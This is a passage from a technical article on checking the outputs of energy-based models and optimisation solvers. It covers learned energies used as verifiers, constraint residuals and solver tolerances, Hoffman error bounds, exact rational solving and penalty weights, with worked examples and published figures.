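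Even the lowest possible energy shows only that the answer satisfies the rules included in the sum. CRAM's formula has no term for the printed clues because the search holds those cells fixed, so the checker has to compare the answer with the clues separately. Similarly, an N-Queens energy that penalizes only queens that attack each other is 0 on an empty board.

### Why a learned energy has no fixed scale

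Most learned energies have no floor of this kind, and usually even their zero point is arbitrary. Take any energy E(x, y) and add a number c(x) that may differ from one input x to another but is the same for all candidates y. The probability of a candidate becomes

exp(−E(x, y) − c(x)) / Σ_{y′} exp(−E(x, y′) − c(x)),

and the factor exp(−c(x)) cancels. The candidates also keep their order, and the gradient with respect to y is unchanged, so a descent follows exactly the same path to the same output. If the training depends only on these probabilities or on where the descent ends, it does nothing to fix c(x). An energy of −40 on one puzzle and 3 on another is then no evidence that the first answer is more likely to be right.

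Multiplying an energy by a positive number also leaves its lowest candidate unchanged, but the scale matters when someone adds energies from separately trained models, because the model with the larger values can outweigh the others. Dai and Du say that a successful combination depends partly on the relative scales of its components.

The typical energy can vary with the input, as it does in Energy-Based Transformers (EBTs). In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) trained EBTs to predict the next word of a text, among other things, by descending a learned energy. Predictable words such as "the" and "but" reached low energies quickly, while harder words such as "fox" and "problem" stayed at higher ones. Gladstone and colleagues interpret the difference as uncertainty. A rule that rejected every prediction above a fixed energy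 would therefore tend to reject correct but surprising words.

Putting a lower bound on a learned energy doesn't by itself give its values a meaning. In an early version of Chen and colleagues' EBR, the model learned negative terms for path cells on Maze-Hard, a set of 30-by-30 mazes in which it has to find a shortest path. A long detour could therefore have a lower energy than a shorter route. They then passed each term through the function log(1 + e^u), which is always positive, so the total can no longer fall below zero. They observed that path cells now added more energy than open ones, which discourages detours. But the change doesn't guarantee that an output with a small total is a shortest path, or even a path.

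### How recent systems use energy as their own test

Despite these limits, several recent systems use energy to evaluate their own outputs. EBTs do so most directly. Gladstone and colleagues describe the energy as a verifier of predictions. The model starts from several random guesses, improves each by gradient descent, and keeps the one with the lowest final energy. Choosing among five guesses reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 4–8% early in training and by 10–14% later. These figures measure average quality, not how often a low-energy prediction is wrong, because the model always returns its lowest-energy guess and never rejects them all.

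EBR and CRAM work on puzzles with known answers, which makes it possible to count the wrong outputs they accept.

| Model and task | Test the output passed | Share of these outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| EBR, Sudoku-Extreme | Gradient below 0.2 in a single run | 0.21% |
| EBR, Sudoku-Extreme | Lowest energy of five runs | 0.10% |
| EBR, Maze-Hard | Lowest energy of five runs | 5.2% (11.7% if only the labelled path counts) |
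| CRAM, Sudoku-Extreme | Energy at or below a threshold | None of 1,238,307 |
| CRAM, Maze-Unique | No change to a single cell lowers the energy | None of 3,000 |

The 0.21% comes from Hoover and colleagues, who retrained EBR three times with the published code. It amounts to roughly 860 wrong grids per trained model on a test set of 412,786 puzzles. Chen and colleagues report the other EBR figures. Their headline accuracy on Maze-Hard is 88.3%, with an output counted as correct only if it matches the one shortest path in the answer key. Many mazes have several equally short paths, and the accuracy is 94.8% if any of them counts as correct.

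Choosing by energy helped much more on Sudoku than on mazes. On Sudoku-Extreme, keeping the lowest-energy result of five runs removed about five sixths of the errors that single runs made. On Maze-Hard, counting any shortest path as correct, accuracy rose only from 94.07% to 94.77%, and about seven eighths of the errors remained. Either all five runs often failed on the same maze, or a wrong path often had lower energy than a right one. The accuracy figures alone can't show which. For Sudoku, Chen and colleagues compared choosing by energy with choosing by the answer key, and the results were close.

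CRAM tests Sudoku grids against an explicit energy threshold. After training, Hoover and colleagues set the threshold by taking the highest energy among the 1,000 training solutions and adding a tolerance of 0.001. The search stops at the first grid whose energy is at or below the threshold. They ran three trained models on all 412,786 test puzzles, for a total of 1,238,358 searches. Of these, 51 used up their budget before finding a grid that met the threshold, and the rest stopped at the correct solution. If the test puzzles are a random sample, a model that makes no errors on 412,786 puzzles very probably has an error rate below about seven in a million on puzzles of the same kind.

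The learned weights explain this result better than the threshold does. In every training run, CRAM learned positive costs for equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, and the costs for all other pairs were zero. It had recovered the rules of Sudoku from solved examples. With weights like these, anyone can test whether a pass guarantees a valid grid. Let k be the smallest of the positive pair costs, let m_i be the lowest of the nine single-cell costs for cell i, and let T be the threshold. A grid with a repeated digit has an energy of at least

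k + m_1 + m_2 + … + m_81.

If this sum is greater than T, no grid with a repeated digit can pass. That guarantee would come from the weights and wouldn't depend on the test results or the search.

Without weights like these, the same kind of threshold can fail, because setting it so that training solutions pass doesn't ensure that wrong grids have higher energies. When Hoover and colleagues trained CRAM on very few puzzles, it converged to many incorrect solutions. They also trained the same form of energy by twelve methods, three of which produced models that stopped at incorrect grids. One of the three, which propagates corrections back through every step of the search, produced a model that solved only 48.8% of the test puzzles.

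CRAM's perfect score on Maze-Unique, a set of mazes with only one path from start to goal, is even weaker evidence for its energy. Hoover and colleagues found that on every maze they used for development, an empty board, with no path drawn, had a lower energy than the solution. The model succeeds because its search starts with every open cell marked as part of the path, and each move switches off one dead-end cell until only the true path is left. A solver that found the lowest energy exactly would return the wrong answer on those mazes, and so would anyone who chose between the empty board and the solution by recomputing their energies.

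An extended version of CRAM for Maze-Hard solved 999 of 1,000 mazes in each of three training runs, and all three stopped at a wrong answer on the same maze. A six-cell dead end next to the true path stayed switched on because the learned costs favoured keeping each of its cells on while the others were on.

### The dispute over a learned energy as verifier

Gladstone and colleagues give the fullest argument for treating a learned energy as a verifier. Checking an answer, such as a path through a maze, is often much easier than finding one. They conclude that a model trained to judge answers may generalise better, for example from small mazes to large ones, than a model trained to produce them. The approach also needs no written rules, so it can be applied to text and images, where nobody can list the conditions for a good output.

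The results on puzzles support part of this case, since learned energies are often good at ranking candidates. When Chen and colleagues stopped EBR far too early, single runs solved only 74.2% of the Sudoku puzzles, but choosing the lowest-energy result of eight raised this to 95.7%. In many of the mixed sets, a correct grid evidently had lower energy than the incorrect ones.

The main objection is that the search has already lowered the same energy that is now used to check its result. A learned energy is too low for some wrong answers, and a search for low energy tends to find those answers, especially as it tries more candidates. Recomputing the energy can't reveal this kind of error, because the same weights give the same low value again. A search and a verifier that use the same learned energy share all of its mistakes, whereas two separately written programs may or may not share one.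 The maze argument doesn't answer this objection, because confirming a path is easy when each step can be tested against the walls, and a learned energy only approximates that test.

Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge the problem in earlier systems with a separate generator and verifier, where the generator could find outputs that the verifier overrated. They claim that combining the two in one model resolves this. However, they also compare their training to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to fool a discriminator that tries to tell real examples from generated ones. In an EBT, the energy acts as the discriminator and the descent acts as the generator. The descent also follows the gradient of the energy, which shows which small changes will lower the energy fastest.

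Training might still keep the problem small, because EBTs and EBR both learn from the results of their own descents. When a descent ends at a wrong answer, training changes the energy so that similar descents are more likely to end at the right one. This corrects many of the errors that a search would otherwise exploit, at least on inputs like those in the training data and for searches like those used in training.

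In these experiments, more searching improved the outputs, whereas it should have made them worse if the searches mostly exploited errors in the energy. Chen and colleagues trained EBR with at most four rounds of descent per puzzle, but its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme kept rising, from 92.0% after eight rounds to 99.4% after 64. Oarga and Du search with many candidates at once and regularly replace high-energy candidates with copies of low-energy ones. They tested this on 3-SAT problems of about the same size as those in the training data. When they increased the number of candidates from 8 to 1,024, the number of problems solved rose from 30 to 91 out of 100.

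Oarga and Du warn that adding up many learned energies can give an invalid answer a lower total than a valid one. To counter this, they trained the combined energy further on complete solutions. Without this step, the method solved 57 of the 100 problems instead of 91.

Hoover and colleagues also tested their retrained EBR on graphs with eight points, which the model had to colour without conflicts. Single runs left no conflicts. When they kept the lowest-energy result of 20 runs, the three trained models averaged 2.7 conflicting lines in total across the 255 test graphs. If the single run was one of the 20, as in Chen and colleagues' tests, then an invalid colouring sometimes had lower energy than a valid one from the same 20 runs. The result varied widely among the three models, and the average could come from one model with eight conflicts and two with none. Chen and colleagues found no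 conflicts in either setting, and on larger N-Queens boards, choosing by energy in the same way raised the retrained model's accuracy from 99.31% to 99.99%.

On this evidence, a learned energy is useful for choosing among candidates but a poor basis for accepting one. To help with choosing, the energy only has to rank a right answer above the wrong ones for the same input, and it can be useful even if it sometimes fails. To accept a single output, a user needs to know how often outputs with such a low energy are wrong. The energy doesn't contain that information, which has to come from tests against known answers, as in the table above, or from an exact check of the output.

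### Using written rules instead

An alternative is to choose among outputs using an energy built from the task's known rules. Chen and colleagues describe one such system, Zhao and Tang's Energy-Guided Recursive Model (ERM), which uses these energies to select among solutions from existing reasoning models. If the energy counts broken rules, it cannot fall below zero. If the reasoning model did not use that energy to find its solutions, a low value is not a product of the search.

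Chen and colleagues acknowledge ERM's strong results but object that someone has to design its energy around the rules of each task, which limits how widely the method applies. They add that EBR performs better without such help. Their objection is reasonable for ERM as a general problem-solving method, but it barely applies to using the rules as a check, since the rules of Sudoku are the same whichever model filled in the grid.

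Oarga and Du's method lies between the two, because a person supplies the structure of the problem and the model learns the individual terms. For 3-SAT, the person has to list the clauses before the program can add up their energies. But anyone with that list can test each clause exactly by looking up the values of its three variables. The learned terms give the search gradients to follow, but checking an answer doesn't require them. Their graph colourings can also be checked without the learned terms.

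Their crossword experiment is different because nobody has a formula for whether a word answers its clue. Instead, a model learned to score how well a word fits a clue, and the program added up these scores for all the words across and down. A program can easily check that every square is full, and crossing words always agree in a finished grid because each square holds a single letter. Over 20 puzzles, 80.4% of the letters were right but only 50.5% of the words. Without an answer key, a user who wants to know which words to trust can consult the learned energy, or read the clues and judge.

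## Measuring constraint violations, and what "feasible within tolerance" leaves open

When a task's constraints are written down, a checker can measure how much an output violates each one. This amount is the residual, and it is zero if the output meets the constraint. The calculation depends on the kind of constraint.

| Constraint | Residual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | The distance between the two sides | Shares that must add up to 1 add up to 0.98: residual 0.02 |
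| Inequality | The excess over the limit, or zero if there is none | A and B weigh 9 and the capacity is 8: residual 1 |
| Whole number | The distance to the nearest whole number | Three quarters of item B: residual 0.25 |
| Yes-or-no rule | 0 if the rule holds, 1 if it fails | A line joins two points of the same colour: residual 1 |

The relaxed packing answer takes all of A and three quarters of B. Its capacity residual is 0 and its largest whole-number residual is 0.25. Rounding up to all of B lowers the whole-number residual to 0 but raises the capacity residual to 1, so the checker has to measure residuals after rounding.

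### Why an average is not enough

In a large problem with thousands of residuals, reporting only their average can hide a violation. If one yes-or-no rule fails and 999 hold, the output is invalid, but the average residual is only 0.001. The worst residual is 1, which makes the failure clear.

Roketlishvili and colleagues report both kinds of figure for graph colouring. They tested their model, whose learned energy is convex, on 100 graphs from each of several families. These include Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which lines join pairs of points at random; regular expanders, which are well connected and have the same number of lines at every point; and Paley graphs, which are dense and highly symmetrical.

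| Graph family | Lines per graph | Average conflicts | Valid colourings out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, small | 29–76 | 2.2 | 29 |
| Erdős–Rényi, large | 193–225 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Regular expander, small | 63–120 | 4.2 | 20 |
| Paley | 171–465 | 1.8 | 59 |

Colourings of the small Erdős–Rényi graphs averaged 2.2 conflicts, so well over 90% of the edges had no conflict, yet 71 of the 100 colourings were invalid. If both figures describe the same runs, the invalid colourings averaged about 3.1 conflicts. The average is also a poor guide to the number of valid colourings. The large Erdős–Rényi graphs and the small expanders have similar averages, but the model coloured five times as many of the expanders correctly.

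The 3-SAT results follow the same pattern. Each formula had 20 variables and 91 clauses, and the outputs satisfied 99.59% of the clauses, leaving an average of about 0.37 broken clauses per formula. But the model satisfied every clause in only 69.65% of the formulas. This is roughly the rate expected if clauses failed independently, since 0.9959⁹¹ is about 0.69. By the same calculation, the model would satisfy every clause of a 1,000-clause formula less than 2% of the time. For formulas with 218 clauses, the calculation predicts about 45 solved out of 100, and Oarga and Du found 43.

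A small change in the average can also hide a larger change in what matters to the user. When Roketlishvili and colleagues ran 64 searches per formula instead of one and kept the result with the lowest energy, the share of satisfied clauses rose only from 99.53% to 99.59%, while the share of fully solved formulas rose from 66.04% to 69.65%.

Measuring only some of the constraints can also give a misleadingly small figure. In the N-Queens puzzle, the entries in each row and column of a relaxed board have to add up to 1, and Roketlishvili and colleagues found that these sums were off by less than 0.001. But the sums don't measure whether queens share a diagonal, and with a single search per board, only 13% of the decoded eight-queens boards were valid.

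A checker should cover every constraint and report the worst residual, the constraint where it occurs, and the number of broken constraints. For measured quantities, it should also report the total residual, because thousands of tiny residuals can add up.

### Tolerances and units

Computers usually calculate in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits and cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. If a bag has a capacity of 0.3, a checker that required a residual of exactly zero would reject two items weighing 0.1 and 0.2, although they fit. Solvers therefore use a tolerance, the largest residual they treat as zero.

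The table lists the default tolerances of three solvers. The figures for Gurobi, a commercial solver, come from Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. Those for the open-source solvers HiGHS and SCS come from *Tolerances and numerical issues*, a tutorial for JuMP, a language for writing optimisation problems.

| Solver | Tolerance for constraints | Tolerance for whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
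| HiGHS | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| SCS | 10⁻⁴ | Does not apply |

Users can change these values, but only within limits. Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol* accepts values from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², so users cannot set it to zero. An answer that such a solver reports as feasible meets the hard constraints within tolerance, but may not meet them all exactly.

Gurobi's tolerances are absolute. The solver compares the residual with the same fixed number whatever the size of the quantities, so whether a solution passes depends on the units. Suppose the weights in the packing problem are in kilograms, and somebody enters them in millions of tonnes instead. The capacity becomes 8 × 10⁻⁹, and the three items together weigh 12 × 10⁻⁹. The residual is 4 × 10⁻⁹, far below the tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so the solver accepts a load that is 50% too heavy.

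Large numbers cause the opposite problem. An example from JuMP is a power plant with a budget of $200 million, entered in dollars. With an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the plan may exceed the budget by no more than a millionth of a cent. Floating-point numbers near 200 million are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a single rounding error can make a correct plan fail. Entering the budget in millions of dollars avoids this.

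A relative tolerance divides the residual by the size of the constraint, for example by its limit. The overloaded bag then has a relative residual of 4/8 = 0.5 in any unit. Dividing by the limit fails when the limit is zero, so some solvers combine absolute and relative tolerances. SCS, for example, uses both, each set to 10⁻⁴ by default. A relative tolerance may also be too loose for a large quantity. On a budget of $200 million, a tolerance of one millionth allows an overspend of $200, and the people who set the budget must decide whether that matters.

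Gurobi demonstrates the effect of units on a test problem with 975 constraints and 2,172 variables. A script multiplied the units of the variables by random factors, which leaves the problem mathematically the same. With factors of up to 10⁷ in either direction, the solver still found the correct optimal value but warned of a constraint violation of 839,220, which a check of the optimal value alone would have missed. With factors of up to 10⁸, it reported that the problem was infeasible or unbounded.

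Solvers also rescale problems before they search. An answer can be feasible within tolerance in the rescaled problem but infeasible once the solver converts it back. According to JuMP's documentation, a solver may then report an optimal solution and, in a separate field, report that the same solution is infeasible. An independent checker avoids this by measuring every residual in the units of the original problem.

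### When a small residual is far from a feasible answer

Even in sensible units, a small residual does not guarantee that a feasible answer is close. Take two numbers x and y with three constraints:

y ≤ 0,  y ≥ 0.000001x,  x ≥ 0.

The first constraint keeps y at or below 0, and the other two keep it at or above 0. So y must be 0, which forces x to be 0, and (0, 0) is the only feasible point. At (1, 0), the first and third constraints hold, and the second fails by 0.000001. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts this point, although it is a distance of 1 from the only feasible point. If the energy is −x, the accepted point has energy −1, while the feasible point has energy 0.

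This happens because the lines y = 0 and y = 0.000001x meet at (0, 0) at a very small angle, so a point can be far from (0, 0) and still be close to both lines.

In 1952 Alan Hoffman proved that, for linear constraints, the distance can exceed the residual only by a limited factor. Write the constraints as Au ≤ b, where u is the output, each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one constraint, and b holds the limits. If at least one feasible point exists, then

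distance from u to the nearest feasible point ≤ H(A) × ‖(Au − b)₊‖.

The subscript + replaces negative entries by zero, so (Au − b)₊ is the list of residuals. The double bars stand for its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Peña, Vera and Zuluaga (2019), in *New characterizations of Hoffman constants for systems of linear constraints*, point out that the constant H(A) depends only on the coefficients and not on the limits or the output. *Explicit Bounds on Hoffman Constants for Sparse Polyhedral Regularizers* (2026) explains that the bound is appealing because it turns residuals, which are easy to calculate, into a guarantee about distance.

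H(A) is the largest possible ratio of distance to residual. For a single constraint, it is 1 divided by the Euclidean length of the row of coefficients. Multiplying the constraint by 1,000 makes its residual 1,000 times larger and H(A) 1,000 times smaller, so the guaranteed distance stays the same. For the three constraints on x and y, the point (1, 0) shows that H(A) is at least a million. The worst case is the point (1, 0.0000005), which violates the first two constraints by half a millionth each and is at distance 1 from (0, 0), so H(A) is about 1.41 million. To guarantee that a feasible point lies within 0.001 of the output, the Euclidean length of the residual vector would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

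Peña and colleagues relate the constant H(A) to how close the constraints are to changing qualitatively. When H(A) is large, changing the coefficients by only about 1/H(A) can be enough. In the example, replacing 0.000001 by 0 makes the two lines coincide, so every point with y = 0 and x ≥ 0 becomes feasible, including (1, 0). If the coefficient came from a measurement accurate to only five decimal places, nobody could tell which problem is the real one.

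The practical obstacle is knowing H(A), or at least an upper bound on it. Peña and colleagues call H(A) notoriously difficult to compute. Their formula takes the largest value over many subsets of the constraints, so a single subset gives only a lower bound. A guarantee needs an upper bound, which has to account for all the subsets. *Complexity of Error Bounds for Systems of Linear Inequalities* (2025) finds that the number of subproblems to verify may grow exponentially in the worst case. Linear equations are easier, and *Radial-type error bounds for semidefinite feasibility problems without strict feasibility* (2026) notes that for them the singular values of the coefficient matrix, which standard software can compute, give usable upper bounds.

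JuMP's tutorial describes a case that arose in practice with SCS. The problem is to minimize the first of 8,192 variables, which must all be nonnegative and add up to 1, subject to 13 further constraints. The true minimum is 0.8479, but SCS reported that it had solved the problem with a value of about 0.00003. The largest residual was only 0.00005, but 8,086 of the variables were slightly negative, and together these violations could add up to as much as 0.4. Since the first variable is at least 0.8479 at every feasible point, the output was more than 0.84 away from any feasible point.

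In the tutorial, lowering the absolute tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ led SCS to the right answer, in 400 steps instead of 75. However, the tutorial cautions that there is no direct relationship between the size of the tolerance and the quality of the solution, and that very small tolerances can make a solver much slower.

Hoffman's bound doesn't extend to curved constraints. If the constraint is y² ≤ 0, the only feasible value is 0. An output of y = 0.001 has a residual of 0.000001, so its distance from 0 is 1,000 times its residual. At y = 0.000001, the residual is 10⁻¹² and the distance is a million times the residual. This ratio grows without limit as y approaches 0, so no constant multiple of the residual bounds the distance for every output.

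The bound doesn't cover whole-number rules either. Items A and B together exceed the capacity of 8 by 1. In the relaxation, taking 0.88 of A and 0.90 of B is feasible and about 0.16 away. But the nearest feasible selection of whole items leaves out A or B, at a distance of 1.

### A switch that is almost off

Whole-number tolerances can do the most damage when a variable acts as a switch. Suppose z is 1 if a factory is open and 0 if it is closed, and x is the amount the factory produces. Modellers often link the two with the constraint

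x ≤ 1,000,000z.

If z is 0, the factory can't produce anything, and if z is 1, the limit is too high to have any effect. But a solver that accepts z = 0.000001 as "off" allows x to be as large as 1.

Suppose opening the factory costs 1,000, each unit earns 5, and customers buy at most 100 units. The energy is the cost minus the earnings, 1000z − 5x.

| z | x | Energy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Feasible, and the best answer |
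| 1 | 100 | 500 | Feasible |
| 0.000001 | 1 | −4.999 | Accepted with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.00001 | 10 | −49.99 | Accepted with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ |

The factory can't cover its costs, so the best decision is to keep it closed. In the last two rows, it appears to make a profit because it produces goods while paying almost none of the opening cost. These answers have lower energy than any feasible one, so a search for low energy will favour them. Gurobi calls the unintended production "trickle flows".

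The modeller can prevent most of this by choosing a smaller number in the constraint. Customers buy at most 100 units, so x ≤ 100z is sufficient. With z = 0.00001, the factory can then produce at most 0.001 units, which earn 0.005 and cost 0.01, so exploiting the tolerance loses money. Gurobi also suggests replacing the constraint with an explicit rule that x must be 0 whenever z is 0, although this often takes more computing time. It warns that tightening the whole-number tolerance often slows the solver significantly and has limited success, and instead recommends a separate setting that makes the solver work harder to avoid such solutions.

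### Answers to problems that have none

A tolerance can also lead a solver to accept a point when no feasible point exists. The constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰ contradict each other, but x = 0 violates the second by only 10⁻¹⁰, so Gurobi can report the problem as feasible. JuMP's tutorial shows HiGHS doing this with a variable that must be at least 0 and equal to −10⁻⁸. HiGHS returned 0 and reported the problem as solved. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, it correctly reported that no solution exists. Hoffman's bound does not apply here because it assumes that a feasible point exists.

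Whether a solver reports a problem as feasible can even depend on where the search starts. An example in the JuMP documentation combines the switch constraint x ≤ 1,000,000z with x ≥ 1 and z ≤ 0.5. Because z has to be 0 or 1, z ≤ 0.5 forces it to 0, so x can be at most 0, which contradicts x ≥ 1. HiGHS reported that the problem was infeasible, but when given x = 1 and z = 0.000001 as a starting point, it reported that the same problem was feasible. According to the JuMP documentation, this is not a bug, because the suggested point meets every constraint within the tolerance.

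These examples are deliberately extreme, and solvers usually make such decisions correctly. In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) rechecked the critical decisions of the solver SCIP in exact arithmetic. SCIP splits a problem into smaller and smaller subproblems, and drops a subproblem when it has found a solution there, when none exists, or when none could beat the best solution so far. Hoen and Gleixner used 57 problems that were easy for SCIP and 50 that earlier researchers had selected as numerically difficult.

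In the vast majority of cases, every decision was correct. On the difficult problems, errors typically affected fewer than ten of the dropped subproblems. This is good evidence for ordinary planning problems, but it comes from a solver that was not designed to exploit its tolerances, on problems that other people had written with some care. It doesn't establish an error rate for an energy search that pushes against the constraints, and it cannot certify any single output. Hoen and Gleixner mention chip verification, auctions and mathematical proofs as uses for which a floating-point solver often isn't trustworthy enough.

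### Rounding first and checking again

The cheapest remedy is to remove the whole-number residuals before testing anything else. JuMP describes a procedure for this:

1. Round every whole-number variable to the nearest whole number.
2. Fix these values and solve the problem again for the remaining variables.
3. Check the new answer against all the original constraints.

In the factory example, rounding changes z from 0.000001 to 0. The old production of x = 1 now exceeds its limit of 0 by 1, which is a million times the residual before rounding. Solving again for x gives 0, and the recomputed energy is 0 instead of −4.999. In the version with the contradictory constraints, rounding also gives z = 0, but solving again for x fails because no x is both at least 1 and at most 0.

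Hoen and Gleixner use "solution error" for this kind of failure, in which a solver accepts whole-number values that no choice of the other variables can complete. Such an error proves only that those values don't work, and different ones might, as A and C do in the packing problem.

If the output and the data are all whole numbers, the second step is unnecessary and the third needs no tolerance. Floating-point arithmetic is exact for whole numbers up to about 9 × 10¹⁵, and a program can use exact integers beyond that. A Sudoku, a graph colouring, a 3-SAT assignment or a selection of whole items should have a residual of exactly zero. In these problems, a tolerance has no benefit and may let a badly scaled violation through.

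### Calculating with fractions

When a problem includes fractional quantities, the checker can store each number as a ratio of two whole numbers. Then 1/10 + 2/10 equals exactly 3/10, and the checker accepts the two items that fit the bag exactly. But it has to read the numbers from the original text. If another program has already stored 0.1 in floating point, the stored value is slightly larger than 1/10, and the checker will be checking a slightly different problem even if its arithmetic is exact.

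Exact arithmetic rejects many outputs that are right to ten digits. Suppose a constraint requires 3x = 1 and the search returns x = 0.3333. The residual is 0.0001, and adding more digits makes it smaller but never zero. A repair step can look for a simple fraction nearby. Written as a continued fraction,

0.3333 = 1/(3 + 1/3333).

Because 3333 is large, the last part contributes very little, and dropping it leaves 1/3, which satisfies the constraint exactly. Hoen and Gleixner use this method to recover exact values from floating-point ones. The recovered fraction can be a guess because the checker tests it.

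Guessing each number separately may not work when there are many linear constraints. The repair then takes the constraints that hold with equality at the solver's answer, solves those equations again in fractions, and tests the result against all the other constraints. If that fails too, Hoen and Gleixner use a slower, exact solver for linear problems.

### What exact solving costs

The most thorough option is to run the whole search without tolerances. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a new mode of SCIP that does this for linear problems with whole-number variables, provided all the data are rational numbers. The mode reads the input exactly. It still uses floating-point arithmetic for much of the work, but it rounds in whichever direction keeps each conclusion valid and switches to exact arithmetic when this is not enough.

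SCIP's heuristics still work in floating point, and their solutions rarely satisfy the constraints exactly. The exact mode therefore rounds and fixes the integer variables, then solves for the rest using exact rational arithmetic. Because this repair takes time, the exact mode starts with the most promising candidates. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) describes a similar repair in an earlier exact solver.

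Hojny and colleagues compared the exact mode with SCIP's ordinary mode on a standard collection of test problems, with a two-hour time limit and three random seeds per instance. They also ran the ordinary mode without any of the features that the exact mode lacks, to separate the effect of exactness on performance from the effect of the missing features.

| Mode | Instances solved | Average time on the 153 instances that all three solved |
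|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 seconds |
| Ordinary, with the same features | 235 | 223 seconds |
| Ordinary, with all features | 342 | 118 seconds |

On the instances that all three solved, the exact mode took 3.6 times as long as the ordinary mode with the same features and 6.8 times as long as the full version. On the larger set of 350 instances that at least one of them solved, the factors were 2.6 and 10.8. Hojny and colleagues note that the slowdown can be vastly greater or smaller on a particular problem. Part of the slowdown comes from searching more subproblems, since exactly feasible solutions are harder to find and the search has to continue until the gap between its best solution and its bound is exactly zero.

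These figures measure the computation needed to find a best answer and prove that no better one exists. Checking that an output is feasible takes far less, because the checker only has to evaluate each constraint once, using exact fractions. A user can run an energy search in ordinary arithmetic and reserve the exact calculation for its output. The output may need the repair step first, but if it then passes the check, it satisfies the constraints exactly, however approximate the search was.

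The exact mode can also write a certificate for an independent checker, containing the problem in exact form, the solution and the reasoning behind the claimed bounds. Hojny and colleagues report that writing and checking it take no longer than solving the problem. SCIP simplifies the problem before it searches, and the main certificate applies only to the simplified problem. SCIP therefore writes a second certificate that lets a checker confirm that the final solution is feasible in the original problem.

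### Proving that a true solution is nearby

Some constraints have only irrational solutions. If an output y has to satisfy y² = 2, an exact answer is √2, and every fraction leaves a residual. For y = 1.4142, the residual is about 0.00004. In such cases, the checker needs a proof that an exact solution exists close to the output.

Interval arithmetic can provide one. It replaces each number by a range that is certain to contain it, and it rounds the lower end of every result down and the upper end up, so that rounding errors can't push the true value out of the range. The interval Newton test combines this with Newton's method, which follows the slope of a function to find where it is zero. Let f(y) = y² − 2, let m be the output, and let Y be an interval around it. The test computes

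N = m − f(m)/f′(Y),

where f′(Y) is a range that contains every slope of f on Y. Any solution inside Y must also lie in N. If N lies entirely inside Y, and the range of slopes does not include zero, then Y contains exactly one solution. If N and Y don't overlap at all, Y contains none.

For m = 1.4142, take Y from 1.4141 to 1.4143. Then f(m) is −0.00003836, and the slopes 2y range from 2.8282 to 2.8286. Dividing f(m) by these slopes and subtracting the result from m gives N, which runs from about 1.41421356 to 1.41421357 after outward rounding. N lies inside Y, so Y contains exactly one true solution, and it is less than 0.00002 from the output.

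Steve Smale's alpha test, published in 1986, needs only a single point. It multiplies the length of the next Newton step by a number that measures how sharply the function curves there. If the product is below about 0.157, Newton's method converges rapidly from that point to a true solution no more than two step lengths away. At 1.4142, the step is about 0.0000136 long and the curvature number is 0.354. Their product is about 0.000005, far below 0.157, so a solution lies within 0.00003 of the output.

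Both tests extend to several equations with the same number of unknowns. Inequalities need a further step, because the output may satisfy them when the true solution does not. Suppose the problem also requires y ≤ 1.4142. The output 1.4142 meets this condition exactly and misses the equation by 0.00004, within SCS's default tolerance. But all of N lies above 1.4142, so the only solution in Y violates the inequality. If the limit were 1.4143, all of N would lie below it, and the solution would be feasible. If the limit fell inside N, the checker would have to repeat the test with a narrower interval before it could decide.

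Interval tests are sometimes inconclusive. The interval Newton test can't confirm that y² = 0 has a solution, because the slope at y = 0 is zero and so every interval around that point has a range of slopes that includes zero. The equation y² = −10⁻¹² has an almost identical curve but no real solution, and a small residual near y = 0 is not enough to distinguish the two equations. A checker can still prove that y² = 0 is feasible by substituting y = 0, but this works only because it can write the solution down exactly.

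## When penalty terms let the lowest energy break a rule

Many search methods need a single energy with no separate constraints, so modellers can turn each constraint into a penalty term that grows with the residual. The search may then pass through infeasible candidates before reaching a good one. But a penalty only raises the energy of candidates that break a rule, without excluding them. If the penalty is too small, the candidate with the lowest energy breaks the rule, and even a perfect search returns an infeasible output.

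In the packing problem, the excess is the number of units by which a selection exceeds the capacity of 8. A quadratic penalty adds λ × excess² to the energy, and a linear penalty adds λ × excess. The modeller chooses the penalty weight λ, a positive number.

| Selection | Excess | Energy without penalty | With 0.5 × excess² | With 1.5 × excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0 | −16 | −16 | −16 |
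| A and B | 1 | −17 | −16.5 | −15.5 |
| A, B and C | 4 | −23 | −15 | −17 |

With the quadratic penalty and λ = 0.5, taking A and B gives the lowest energy even though they are too heavy together. Replacing C with B raises the value by 1, while the extra unit of weight adds a penalty of only 0.5. For A and C to have the lowest energy, λ must exceed 1. This also rules out taking all three items, because an excess of 4 adds a penalty of 16λ.

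With a linear penalty, taking all three items is the harder case to rule out. Adding B to A and C increases the value by 7 and creates 4 units of excess, so λ must exceed 7/4 = 1.75. A fixed penalty for any violation, as in the idealised energies of Dai and Du, would have to exceed 7.

An auditor who compared only penalised energies would prefer −16.5 to −16 and approve the overweight bag, so the checker has to measure the excess weight directly. The penalty is zero for every feasible selection and leaves their order unchanged. *Linear and Quadratic Penalties for Cardinality Constraints in Unconstrained Binary Optimization* (Kužel, Koniorczyk and Povh, 2026) points out that a feasible output with the lowest penalised energy of all candidates is therefore the best feasible answer for any λ. But someone still has to prove that no candidate has a lower penalised energy.

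### Small violations of continuous constraints

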